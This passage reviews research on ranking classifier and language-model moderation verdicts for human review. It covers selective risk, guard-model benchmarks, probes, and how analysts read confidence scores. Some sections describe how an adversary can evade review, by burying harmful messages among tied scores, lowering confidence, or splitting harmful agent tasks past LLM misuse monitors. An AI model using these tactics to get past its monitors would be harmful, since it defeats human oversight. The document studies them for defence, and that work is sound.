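Analysts' time is limited, so the number of errors they catch depends largely on triage, the choice of which items they check. Researchers usually study triage by simulation. They run a classifier on items with known labels, assume that a person corrects every wrong verdict in the review queue, and count the errors left outside it. The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake, so the results are upper limits on how well the same queue would work with real people.

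### Coverage and risk

In selective prediction, the classifier decides the items it is most certain about and leaves the rest to a person. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the idea to Chow in 1970. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give the usual definitions of coverage, the share of items that the classifier decides alone, and selective risk, its error rate on those items. The risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage as the confidence threshold moves.

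The table lists ten messages in order of the classifier's confidence, from highest to lowest. The classifier flags a message if its harm score is above 0.5. The last column gives the selective risk if the classifier decides the message in that row and all those above it.

| Message | Harm score | Confidence in verdict | Verdict | Truth | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.99 | Benign | Benign | 0% |
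| B | 0.02 | 0.98 | Benign | Harmful | 50% |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | Harmful | Harmful | 33% |
| D | 0.04 | 0.96 | Benign | Benign | 25% |
| E | 0.93 | 0.93 | Harmful | Harmful | 20% |
| F | 0.10 | 0.90 | Benign | Benign | 17% |
| G | 0.85 | 0.85 | Harmful | Harmful | 14% |
| H | 0.30 | 0.70 | Benign | Benign | 13% |
| I | 0.60 | 0.60 | Harmful | Benign | 22% |
| J | 0.45 | 0.55 | Benign | Harmful | 30% |

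If an analyst can check three of ten messages, the classifier decides the other seven, so coverage is 70%. The selective risk is 14%, compared with 30% if nobody checks any messages.

The average of the last column, 0.224, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. A random order would average 0.30, and an order with all three errors at the bottom would give 0.065. Most of the area comes from message B, because an error adds to the risk in its own row and every row below it. B contributes (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10, or 0.193, while J contributes 0.01.

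AURC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so good calibration doesn't ensure a good AURC. Luo and colleagues therefore train language models on ranking directly. Right answers earn a reward and wrong answers incur a penalty, and both are larger when the answer's confidence ranks higher in the batch. In their tests, this gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than Damani and colleagues' calibration reward.

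### Two different queues

An analyst with time for three messages could read the ones with the least certain verdicts (H, I and J) or the ones most likely to be harmful (C, E and G). Reading H, I and J corrects two errors, but reading C, E and G corrects none because the classifier was right about all three.

Which queue is better depends on what happens to messages that nobody reads. If the filter blocks flagged messages automatically, checking C, E and G achieves nothing. But if a flag has no effect until a person acts on it, checking those three stops three harmful messages, while the other queue stops only one, J.

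Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the two queues for toxic comments. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on about a million comments from news sites. One of their measures is the accuracy of the whole system, which is

accuracy with review = accuracy alone + share reviewed × share of reviewed verdicts that were wrong.

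For the ten messages, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 for the least certain queue and 0.7 for the other. Kivlichan and colleagues prefer a similar measure that combines all thresholds, as AUROC does, because accuracy can look too good when most comments are harmless. The least certain queue also did better in the experiments, across different classifiers and review budgets. But both measures give credit only for corrected verdicts, and accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss from leaving J unread is 0.45 × 20 = 9 false alarms, compared with 0.4 for I, although the classifier is almost equally unsure about both.

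Below 0.5, a higher harm score also means a less certain verdict, so the two queues differ only if some messages score above 0.5. Few do when harm is rare and the scores are calibrated. In the running example, flagged messages have a 48% chance of being harmful, so the two queues are identical.

Message B is ninth out of ten in both queues, so an analyst would reach it only after reading eight others. A sender trying to get past the filter wants this position. A 1% random sample of the messages that the filter passes will find only about 1% of such messages, but an organisation that spends its whole review budget on either queue will find none.

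### Opposite errors in Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag*, which Yibo Hu published in July 2026, simulates review for language models that moderate content. It uses about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The benchmarks cover harmful answers, disguised attack prompts, harmless prompts that look dangerous, immoral actions, offensive dialogue and statements about social groups. Hu tested six general models and four guard models, but left one general model, Qwen2.5-32B, out of the ranking because it ran only once and with mixed numerical precision.

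The table gives the general models' errors, with token probabilities as the confidence scores. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of all errors that the reviewer would reach by checking the least certain half. Checking a random half would reach 50%.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Error rate, no review | Error rate on the rest, half reviewed | Errors reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
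| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

Llama flagged almost everything, and OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items. Review helped these two less than it helped the models that were already the most accurate. Half of all items is also a lot to review. If the reviewer checks only the fifth of items that the model is least certain about, they see 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors, and the error rate on the remaining items is 7.3%. For OLMo, they see 28% of the errors, and the error rate on the remaining items is 29.0%.

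The direction of these errors depends partly on the prompt. The models chose option A to flag an item or option B to leave it. When Hu swapped the two letters for four of the models on three benchmarks, the main type of error reversed in four of the 12 cases. On the moral judgement items, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%.

All six general models were overconfident. On average they were about 94% confident and 74% accurate. Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction does not change the order of the confidence scores, so the review results in the table stay the same.

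| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE, token probability | ECE after scaling | ECE, stated confidence | AURC, token probability | AURC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
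| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

Before scaling, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability for every model, but token probability always ranked errors better. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. If it states a confidence of 0.8 every time, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help a reviewer find the errors. If its token probabilities are 0.99 for right verdicts and 0.95 for wrong ones, its ECE is 0.18, but a reviewer who checks the 20 verdicts with the lowest probabilities finds every error.

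The models in *Safety-Flag* stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so many items must have had the same score, which probably explains much of the difference in ranking. Temperature scaling can correct token probabilities that are too high, but no formula can separate items with the same stated confidence. After scaling, token probability also had a lower ECE than stated confidence for five of the six models. A developer with token probabilities and some labelled examples therefore has little reason to use stated confidence for triage. Agreement among five sampled answers ranked errors worse than token probability did for all six models.

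OLMo had the lowest overall token-probability ECE of the five ranked models, at 0.127, but missed the most harmful items, at 54%. An organisation that chose among these models by overall ECE would therefore have chosen the one that missed the most harm. OLMo's ECE was low because it was less confident than the others, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy of 68%. That accuracy is the average of 90% on benign items and 46% on harmful ones. Calculated separately, OLMo's ECE was 0.063 on benign items and 0.310 on harmful ones. Llama had the reverse pattern, with an ECE of 0.730 on benign items and 0.030 on harmful ones.

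The guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. The comparison leaves out the moral judgement items, which guard models are not designed for.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
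| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which accounts for many of its misses.

A low false alarm rate matters more when harm is rare. Suppose these rates hold for 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A filter that flags nothing then has a loss equal to 2,000 false alarms. The best general models by this measure, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, have losses of about 2,015 and 2,017. At their default thresholds, then, none of the general models is better than having no filter. Llama Guard 3 has a loss of about 1,170, even though it misses a third of the harmful messages.

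### Training a second model to decide what to escalate

A developer can also combine several confidence scores. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was right. Its inputs all come from the language model's output and include the probability of the most likely label, that label's lead over the next one, the entropy of the five most likely tokens, and the stated confidence. The language model could also answer that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy didn't cover the case, and the second model used these answers too.

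The second model is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the inputs fitted with a penalty on large weights. A calibration step turns the sum into a probability that the verdict is right, and verdicts below a threshold go to a person. Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized this cost on held-out examples:

cost = c_mis × (wrong verdicts trusted) + c_rev × (right verdicts reviewed) + (c_rev − c_mis) × (wrong verdicts reviewed).

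Here c_mis is the cost of an error that gets through and c_rev is the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues estimated c_mis from customers lost because of moderation errors and c_rev from reviewers' pay, and set c_rev at about 0.64 × c_mis.

On a set of English texts, the second model reduced the cost for all seven language models tested. The cost fell most for GPT-4o mini, from $132 with the best single score to $38, and the number of reviews fell from 331 to 148.

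The formula overstates these savings because it counts each caught error twice. An uncaught error adds c_mis to the cost. Catching it avoids that cost, but the last term also subtracts c_mis. The table shows the GPT-4o mini results without the extra subtraction, using the cost of one uncaught error as the unit. The test set contained 150 errors, and the F1 scores in the paper imply how many each method caught.

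| Method | Reviews | Errors caught | Reviews that found an error | Cost, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | – | 150 |
| Best single score | 331 | 117 | 35% | 245 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | 71% | 140 |

The second model made each review twice as productive, but it lowered the total cost by only about 7% compared with having no reviewers, because a review costs almost two thirds as much as an error. In security work, an error may cost far more than a review. If an error cost 20 times as much as a review, the single score would have a slightly lower total cost at these thresholds (50 against 52) because it caught more errors, though a developer would then choose new thresholds for both.

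The gains were less consistent on a set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, where the second model did not reduce the cost for three of the nine language models. Bachar and colleagues did not test the second model on content altered to mislead the language model. It learns which output patterns went with past errors, so it may not recognise a new kind of error that comes with high confidence on every input.

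### Using probes to find confident errors

A model's activations may show signs of an error even when its answer is confident. Richard Zhe Wang tested this on questions about company accounts in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which shares its title with Biswas's study of attack detectors. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark that requires calculations from financial filings. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of these answers were wrong.

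The table shows the share of errors that a reviewer would find by checking 20% of all answers. The combined score comes from a classifier trained on P(True) and three token-probability scores. Checking answers at random would find 20% of the errors in every column.

| Model | All errors: P(True) | All errors: combined score | All errors: probe | Confident errors: P(True) | Confident errors: combined score | Confident errors: probe |
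|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 38% | 45% | 23% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 38% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 38% | 44% | 22% | 22% | 33% |

The probe's advantage was largest on confident errors. P(True) found fewer of Llama's confident errors than random checking would have, because it filled the queue with answers in which the model showed low confidence. Wang also tried using part of the budget to check the answers that the combined score rated least certain, and the rest to check answers chosen by the probe. This did not reliably find more errors than the probe alone, and for Llama it reduced the share of confident errors found from 26% to 16%.

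Even the best result left 60% of confident errors outside the queue. The probes also worked only for the task they were trained on. Moving a probe between FinQA and another set of financial questions lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16 and usually left it worse than the scores based on the model's output. Nobody had written these questions to mislead the models, so the study doesn't show whether a probe would find errors caused by an attacker.

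### Tied scores and the lowest reachable false-alarm rate

To keep to a review budget, an analyst needs a threshold that produces a queue of the right length. With coarse scores, there may be no such threshold. Suppose a model rates messages from 1 to 10 and gives 5% of benign messages a 10. The strictest threshold that flags anything flags every message rated 10, so the false-alarm rate can't be lower than 5%, or 495 false alarms a day in the running example. If the analyst's budget is 1%, or 100 messages, the only threshold that stays within it is one that flags nothing.

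Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, October 2026) found this problem in language models that rate AI agents' transcripts for signs of misuse. For most models, they averaged five ratings from 1 to 10, which gives finer scores than a single rating. Even so, with Gemma 4 as the monitor, five of the six main combinations of prompt and attack type had no usable threshold at a false-alarm limit of 2%. In the worst combination, the lowest reachable false-alarm rate was 63%.

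Single whole-number ratings also leave large gaps between thresholds. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one rating per step. In a test with attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, above the 10% limit. The only stricter threshold, 10, flagged none of them but detected just 55% of the attacks. Ties can also push a queue over budget even when a threshold looks right on past data. Pramod and colleagues set thresholds to flag 10% of one sample of harmless transcripts, and these flagged nearly 11% of the others on average.

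An analyst who can't review every tied message has to choose among them at random unless other information is available. Suppose 80 of the day's 100 harmful messages also get a 10, so 575 messages share the top rating. If the analyst opens 100 of them at random, they will find 100 × 80/575, or about 14, harmful messages on average. With a score that ordered the tied messages perfectly, they would find all 80 by opening the same number. An adversary can reduce the average found at random to about seven by sending another 500 harmless messages that also get a 10.

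Simulations of triage can overstate a classifier's performance when items have tied scores. If the software takes tied items in the order of the data file, and the file happens to list the harmful ones first, the simulation will count 80 harmful messages as found when a real analyst would find about 14. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) avoid this by averaging over random orders of the tied items.

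A longer scale may not remove the ties, because language models tend to use only a few of its values. When GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. When asked directly which of two tied responses was better, it was right 78.5% of the time, so it could distinguish between many responses that it had scored the same. But sorting 575 tied messages this way would take at least 4,000 comparisons. Where token probabilities are available, using them to break the ties takes almost no extra computation.

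## Studies of how analysts and other people use confidence scores

Simulated reviewers use a confidence score exactly as the designer specifies, but real people may misread it, ignore it or trust it too much. Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before they had AI classifiers, because their analysts also give uncertain judgements to officials who have to act on them.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

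US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. When analysts state a likelihood, ICD 203 requires them to use a term from one of two sets of seven. *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) gives the percentages for each term.

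| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

The directive also requires analysts to explain why they are uncertain, for example because their information is old or has gaps. Agencies rate how well founded a judgement is as low, moderate or high confidence. This analytic confidence differs from a classifier's confidence score, which is a probability.

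Agencies have never quite agreed on what the three levels mean. A research paper from about 2019, which ODNI released in 2024, found that the original 2007 directive required confidence levels but did not define them. All the agencies put most weight on the quality of their sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The 2015 revision told analysts to separate likelihood from confidence. According to the paper, the confusion continued, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate".

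The paper's own example shows how hard the distinction is. It calls "almost certainly" with "low confidence" a nonsensical judgement, but in 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President Bush something very similar about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. He reported low confidence because he could find none of the programme's other parts, and Bush decided not to strike.

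### Three parts of analytic confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, tell the story of the reactor to argue that a single confidence level mixes up three things:

- the reliability of the evidence, meaning how far the judgement rests on facts about the case and not on prior assumptions;
- the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how widely informed people could differ about the probability;
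- the responsiveness to new information, meaning how much the estimate might change with the further study that time and money allow.

How sure analysts are and whether they can learn more may favor different decisions about acting or waiting. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, estimates of the probability that he was there ranged from 60% to 95%. But the analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more, so President Obama had little reason to wait. Analysts were much surer about the Syrian reactor, but they could keep gathering information because it was still years from producing weapons material.

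A classifier's score leaves out all of this. Suppose a simple classifier scores a message by looking at similar past messages. If every rate of harm was equally plausible beforehand, the standard estimate is

harm score = (harmful similar messages + 1) / (similar messages + 2).

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past messages | 998 | 3 |
| Harmful ones among them | 799 | 3 |
| Harm score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
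| Range that holds the true rate with 90% probability | 0.78–0.82 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Score after three more similar messages prove harmless | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the analyst only has to decide whether to open each message now, the two scores can be treated the same way. But they should be treated differently when deciding whether to suspend the sender's account, because another look at message B could easily change the assessment. Message B's score is also much easier to manipulate, since the sender can lower it to 0.50 by sending three harmless messages in the same style.

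Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use these distinctions. In the first of two experiments, 223 national security officials at the US National War College read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave a probability, which varied by 15 percentage points, and one of two statements about each part of analytic confidence. The officials then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with four statements about the proposed action.

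The probability, the amount of disagreement and the scope for new information all had statistically significant effects on support for acting. The effect of the evidence's reliability was just short of significant (p = 0.06). Agreement that decision-makers should gather more information averaged 5.2 or 5.3 when more study could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When more study was unlikely to help, it averaged 4.3 if the analysts mostly agreed and 5.0 if they didn't.

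In the second experiment, 1,000 people without special training forecast political events and rated the three parts on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings varied between questions in consistent ways. Both results come from surveys in which respondents had nothing at stake, but they suggest that at least some people could understand a display that describes the evidence separately from the probability.

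### Learning to correct a biased score

People may also be able to correct for a badly calibrated score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) paid 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the only useful information was the AI's stated confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence, made 50 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

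| Pattern of AI confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upwards | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downwards | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right | 42% | 69% |

People learned to allow for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use standard ones, but reversed scores were much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants given reversed scores were still correct 60% of the time or less, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

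Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

This has the same form as Platt scaling, except that the person does the fitting. On average, b started at 0.60, so people read a confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance of being right. After each trial, they adjusted b and w in proportion to how wrong they had been. In the group with inflated scores, b fell to −1.9. The participants who failed to learn the reversed pattern ended with w near zero, so they had stopped using the score.

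The task was far easier than most triage. The experimenters drew the confidence scores from distributions with so little overlap that a perfect observer could judge the AI correctly 97% of the time. The AUROC was above 0.99, much higher than for most scores from language models. Feedback was also immediate and always correct. An analyst who learns weeks later, or never, that a closed message was a fraud would probably adjust far more slowly.

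### Whether calibration changes what people do

Developers often calibrate scores because they assume people will then use them better. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 150 people who saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and on 175 who played loan officers. Each person saw 20 cases with scores from one of five methods, so each group had only 30 or 35 people.

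Calibration reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's actions followed the calibrated scores no more closely than the uncalibrated ones, and people trusted both equally. One likely reason is that the uncalibrated scores were already fairly good. The result might be different for a guard model with an ECE of 0.3.

A second adjustment did have an effect. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choices under risk, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Its usual formula for how a stated probability p feels is

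w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues took γ = 0.71 from earlier research on Americans. At that value, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 5% feels like 11%, so they displayed more extreme numbers that would feel like the calibrated probabilities. This made people's actions correlate more strongly with the scores than calibration alone did, and the difference was significant in both tasks. Reported trust did not change. Nizri and colleagues show the correlations only in charts.

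People can follow a score more closely without making better decisions, and the adjusted scores are no longer calibrated. An actual probability of 5% appears as about 1.6%. An analyst who compared the displayed scores with the 4.8% threshold from the cost rule would leave messages unopened even when they had as much as a 10% chance of being harmful. The adjustment makes sense only for people who judge scores by feel instead of comparing them with a threshold. Miscalibrated scores can sometimes help people more than calibrated ones. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstating an AI's confidence improved the joint accuracy of people and AI.

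### Confident accusations

A "harmful" verdict is an accusation, and people may resist it for that reason. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Half of the accounts contained lies. Participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict beside each account, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and answered on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

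People's answers were on average 19.4 points closer to the "true" end of the scale than the AI's when it classified an account as a lie, and 5.3 points closer to the "lie" end when it classified an account as true. Among accounts the AI classified as lies, the gap between people's answers and the AI's was wider when the AI's confidence was higher.

This widening is weaker evidence of rejection than the paper's title suggests. A person who ignored the AI and always answered 0 would also be further from a verdict of −45 than from one of −5. If people went halfway from 0 to the AI's score and then moved 7 points towards "true", the average gaps would be almost exactly those that Loconte and colleagues found. These people would lean towards believing the writer, but they would not be especially suspicious of confident accusations.

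People who saw the better AI's verdicts were less accurate than the AI alone, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.90. If everyone had followed the simple rule, the accounts would have stayed in the same order and the AUROC would still have been 0.90. The loss must therefore come from people's judgements of particular accounts and from differences between people. With the weaker AI, people had an AUROC of 0.57 and the AI alone had 0.54, but the difference was not significant.

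Fraud analysts may behave differently, because their job is to find culprits and they usually don't read a personal story first. But fraudsters write convincing stories, and an analyst who overrules the classifier after reading one may be doing what the fraudster wants.

### When people have other things to go on

Experts with several sources of information may hardly use the confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in 24 matches. For each question, a team of players first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. The teams made 1,440 such decisions.

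An AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched to its answer. In recorded discussions, teams relied on agreement with or between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0% and on the confidence scores in only 2.2%. They had good reason to neglect the scores, since decisions that relied on them were right only 52.3% of the time. In one case, an AI gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence while the other gave the right one with 87%. The AIs came from different developers, so their scores were not on the same scale.

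The teams still improved, from 42.8% accuracy on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. That is higher than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. They also got better with practice at choosing between AIs that disagreed.

But agreement sometimes misled them. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI repeated the mistake, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. An adversary who can fool two classifiers at once would therefore exploit the signal these experts used most. Gor and colleagues did not experimentally vary the confidence scores, so the study can't show what better scores would have done. The AIs also used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

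### Security alerts

The setting closest to the running example is a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts decide which alerts to investigate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display for these analysts with a calibrated probability, a label for low, medium or high uncertainty, and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert. The recommendation follows the cost rule, so when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the display recommends escalating any alert with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%.

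The study compared three displays on recorded network traffic, using logistic regression and random forest classifiers. The penalty in the table is 10 for each miss plus 1 for each false alarm.

| Classifier | Display | Rule for escalating | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Verdict only | Score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Uncalibrated score | Score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
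| Logistic regression | Proposed display | Calibrated score of at least 0.091 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Verdict only | Score of at least 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Uncalibrated score | Score of at least 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Proposed display | Calibrated score of at least 0.091 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Nobody saw any of these displays. Each "display" is the rule in the third column, and Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who see an uncalibrated score would escalate only at 0.7 or above. The results show that a lower threshold catches more attacks, but not that the display would lead anyone to use one. Even with the assumed 0.7 threshold, the uncalibrated score did slightly better than the bare verdict for the random forest.

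The uncertainty labels had no effect on the results either. Alerts labelled highly uncertain go to an analyst even if their probability is below the threshold. But these alerts have probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, and the threshold is 0.091, so they would go to an analyst without the label.

The study with people is still a plan. In it, 25 cybersecurity students and 15 practitioners would each triage the same alerts under all three displays, in different orders and without feedback. Chowdhury and Tanvir would measure misses, false alarms, total cost and time per alert. This would directly test the assumption about the 0.7 threshold, although participants may remember some alerts after seeing them three times.

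### What government analysts and officials ask for

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports what people in the UK government said they need from AI-based intelligence. The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. Sixteen senior officials also took part in an election security exercise that used outputs from an imaginary classifier.

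The officials examined the classifier's outputs much more closely than they would other intelligence. They wanted confirmation from sources that a person could interpret, and they trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Their technical knowledge varied widely. Some asked how the developers had trained and tested the model, while one official knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

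Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting results in layers of detail. The main report should make sense to any reader, with technical results available on request. Analysts would see the model's error rates and the source of its training data, and would reduce these to two ratings, for accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help them choose the wording of the final report.

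That last step suits busy ministers, but it repeats the problem that Friedman and Zeckhauser describe. A classifier with a good record on ordinary messages and no record on a new kind of attack could get the same single rating as one with a middling record on both. An analyst deciding which messages to open needs to know which kind of classifier they are using.

There is little other evidence from analysts themselves. *Yes, No, Maybe So*, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a plan to interview analysts while they look at uncertainty information from AI models, but it has no results yet.

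### Numbers, words, bands and recommended actions

The argument over how to display uncertainty is old. *ICs Struggle to Express* describes a 1976 experiment in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main series of reports. According to the paper that ODNI released, the agency also used letters to show confidence in the sources, and later dropped the trial.

The case for using numbers instead of words is strongest when harm is rare. In the running example, not opening a message that has a 5% chance of harm has the same expected loss as one false alarm, and not opening one that has a 20% chance has the same expected loss as four. Directive 203 calls both chances "very unlikely". An analyst should open every message in this band, but the words suggest the opposite. An ordinary unflagged message, with a 0.1% chance of harm, is below the lowest value on the scale.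 People can also learn to correct a number that is consistently too high or too low, as Li and Steyvers's participants did.

The argument for expressing confidence in words is that they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. But critics say that analytic confidence levels, which are verbal, look more exact than they are, so using words doesn't reliably solve the problem. Words suit a report to a minister about a single event better than a queue of thousands of messages.

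Bands can work for triage if an organisation chooses the edges itself. It could put one edge at 4.8%, where the decision changes, and others at lower probabilities to separate rare harms from very rare ones. It should still sort messages within each band by the underlying probability, because otherwise messages in the same band would be tied, as they are with a coarse score.

A recommended action saves the analyst from applying the cost rule hundreds of times a day. It also hides the costs behind the recommendation, so an analyst who knows that today's target is unusually valuable can't easily adjust it. Showing the probability and the threshold next to the recommendation would avoid this problem. But if an attacker has lowered the score, the analyst would still have no reason to look further after seeing "close".

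None of these studies compares all four formats with real users. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025) evaluates eight visual ways to mark uncertain passages in AI-written summaries for intelligence analysis, a different task from ranking messages. For triage, the most defensible format at present is a number with a recommended action, plus a separate note on the evidence behind the score, such as how many similar messages the classifier has processed. Friedman and Zeckhauser's results suggest that people would use such a note.

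### The missing opponent

None of these experiments includes an opponent who manipulates the displayed score. The scores in Li and Steyvers's experiment follow a fixed pattern, Loconte and colleagues assigned their AI's verdicts, and Chowdhury and Tanvir used recorded attacks that don't respond to the defence. Hughes and colleagues did not study tampering with AI systems but recommend it for future research.

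Of the conditions Li and Steyvers tested, reversed confidence most resembles an attack. The most damaging attack in the earlier experiments on image classifiers lowered confidence in right labels and raised it in wrong ones, and the reversed group saw roughly the same pattern. Nearly half of that group failed to learn the pattern, even with perfect feedback after every trial.

An attacker could do more harm by leaving the scores alone at first. By the end of the experiment, people in the standard group took 80% confidence to mean about a 98% chance that the AI was right, and their experience justified this. If an attacker then caused wrong verdicts at 80% confidence, people would accept nearly all of them until feedback arrived. An experiment could test this by changing how confidence relates to accuracy halfway through without warning, delaying the feedback, and counting the harmful messages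 that people let through before they notice the change.

Some intelligence agencies already lower their analytic confidence when a source has the opportunity to deceive them. Security teams could do the same for classifier scores. A message from an unknown sender would keep its harm score but carry a lower rating for the evidence, because the sender controls every word of it. An experiment with a real opponent could also test whether analysts would then check more of the messages that need checking.

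## What classifiers in use have shown

Records from classifiers in use show some of the ways real attackers respond to them. But these records seldom include a calibration figure, and they usually lack labels for the items the classifier missed.

### Four years of Android malware

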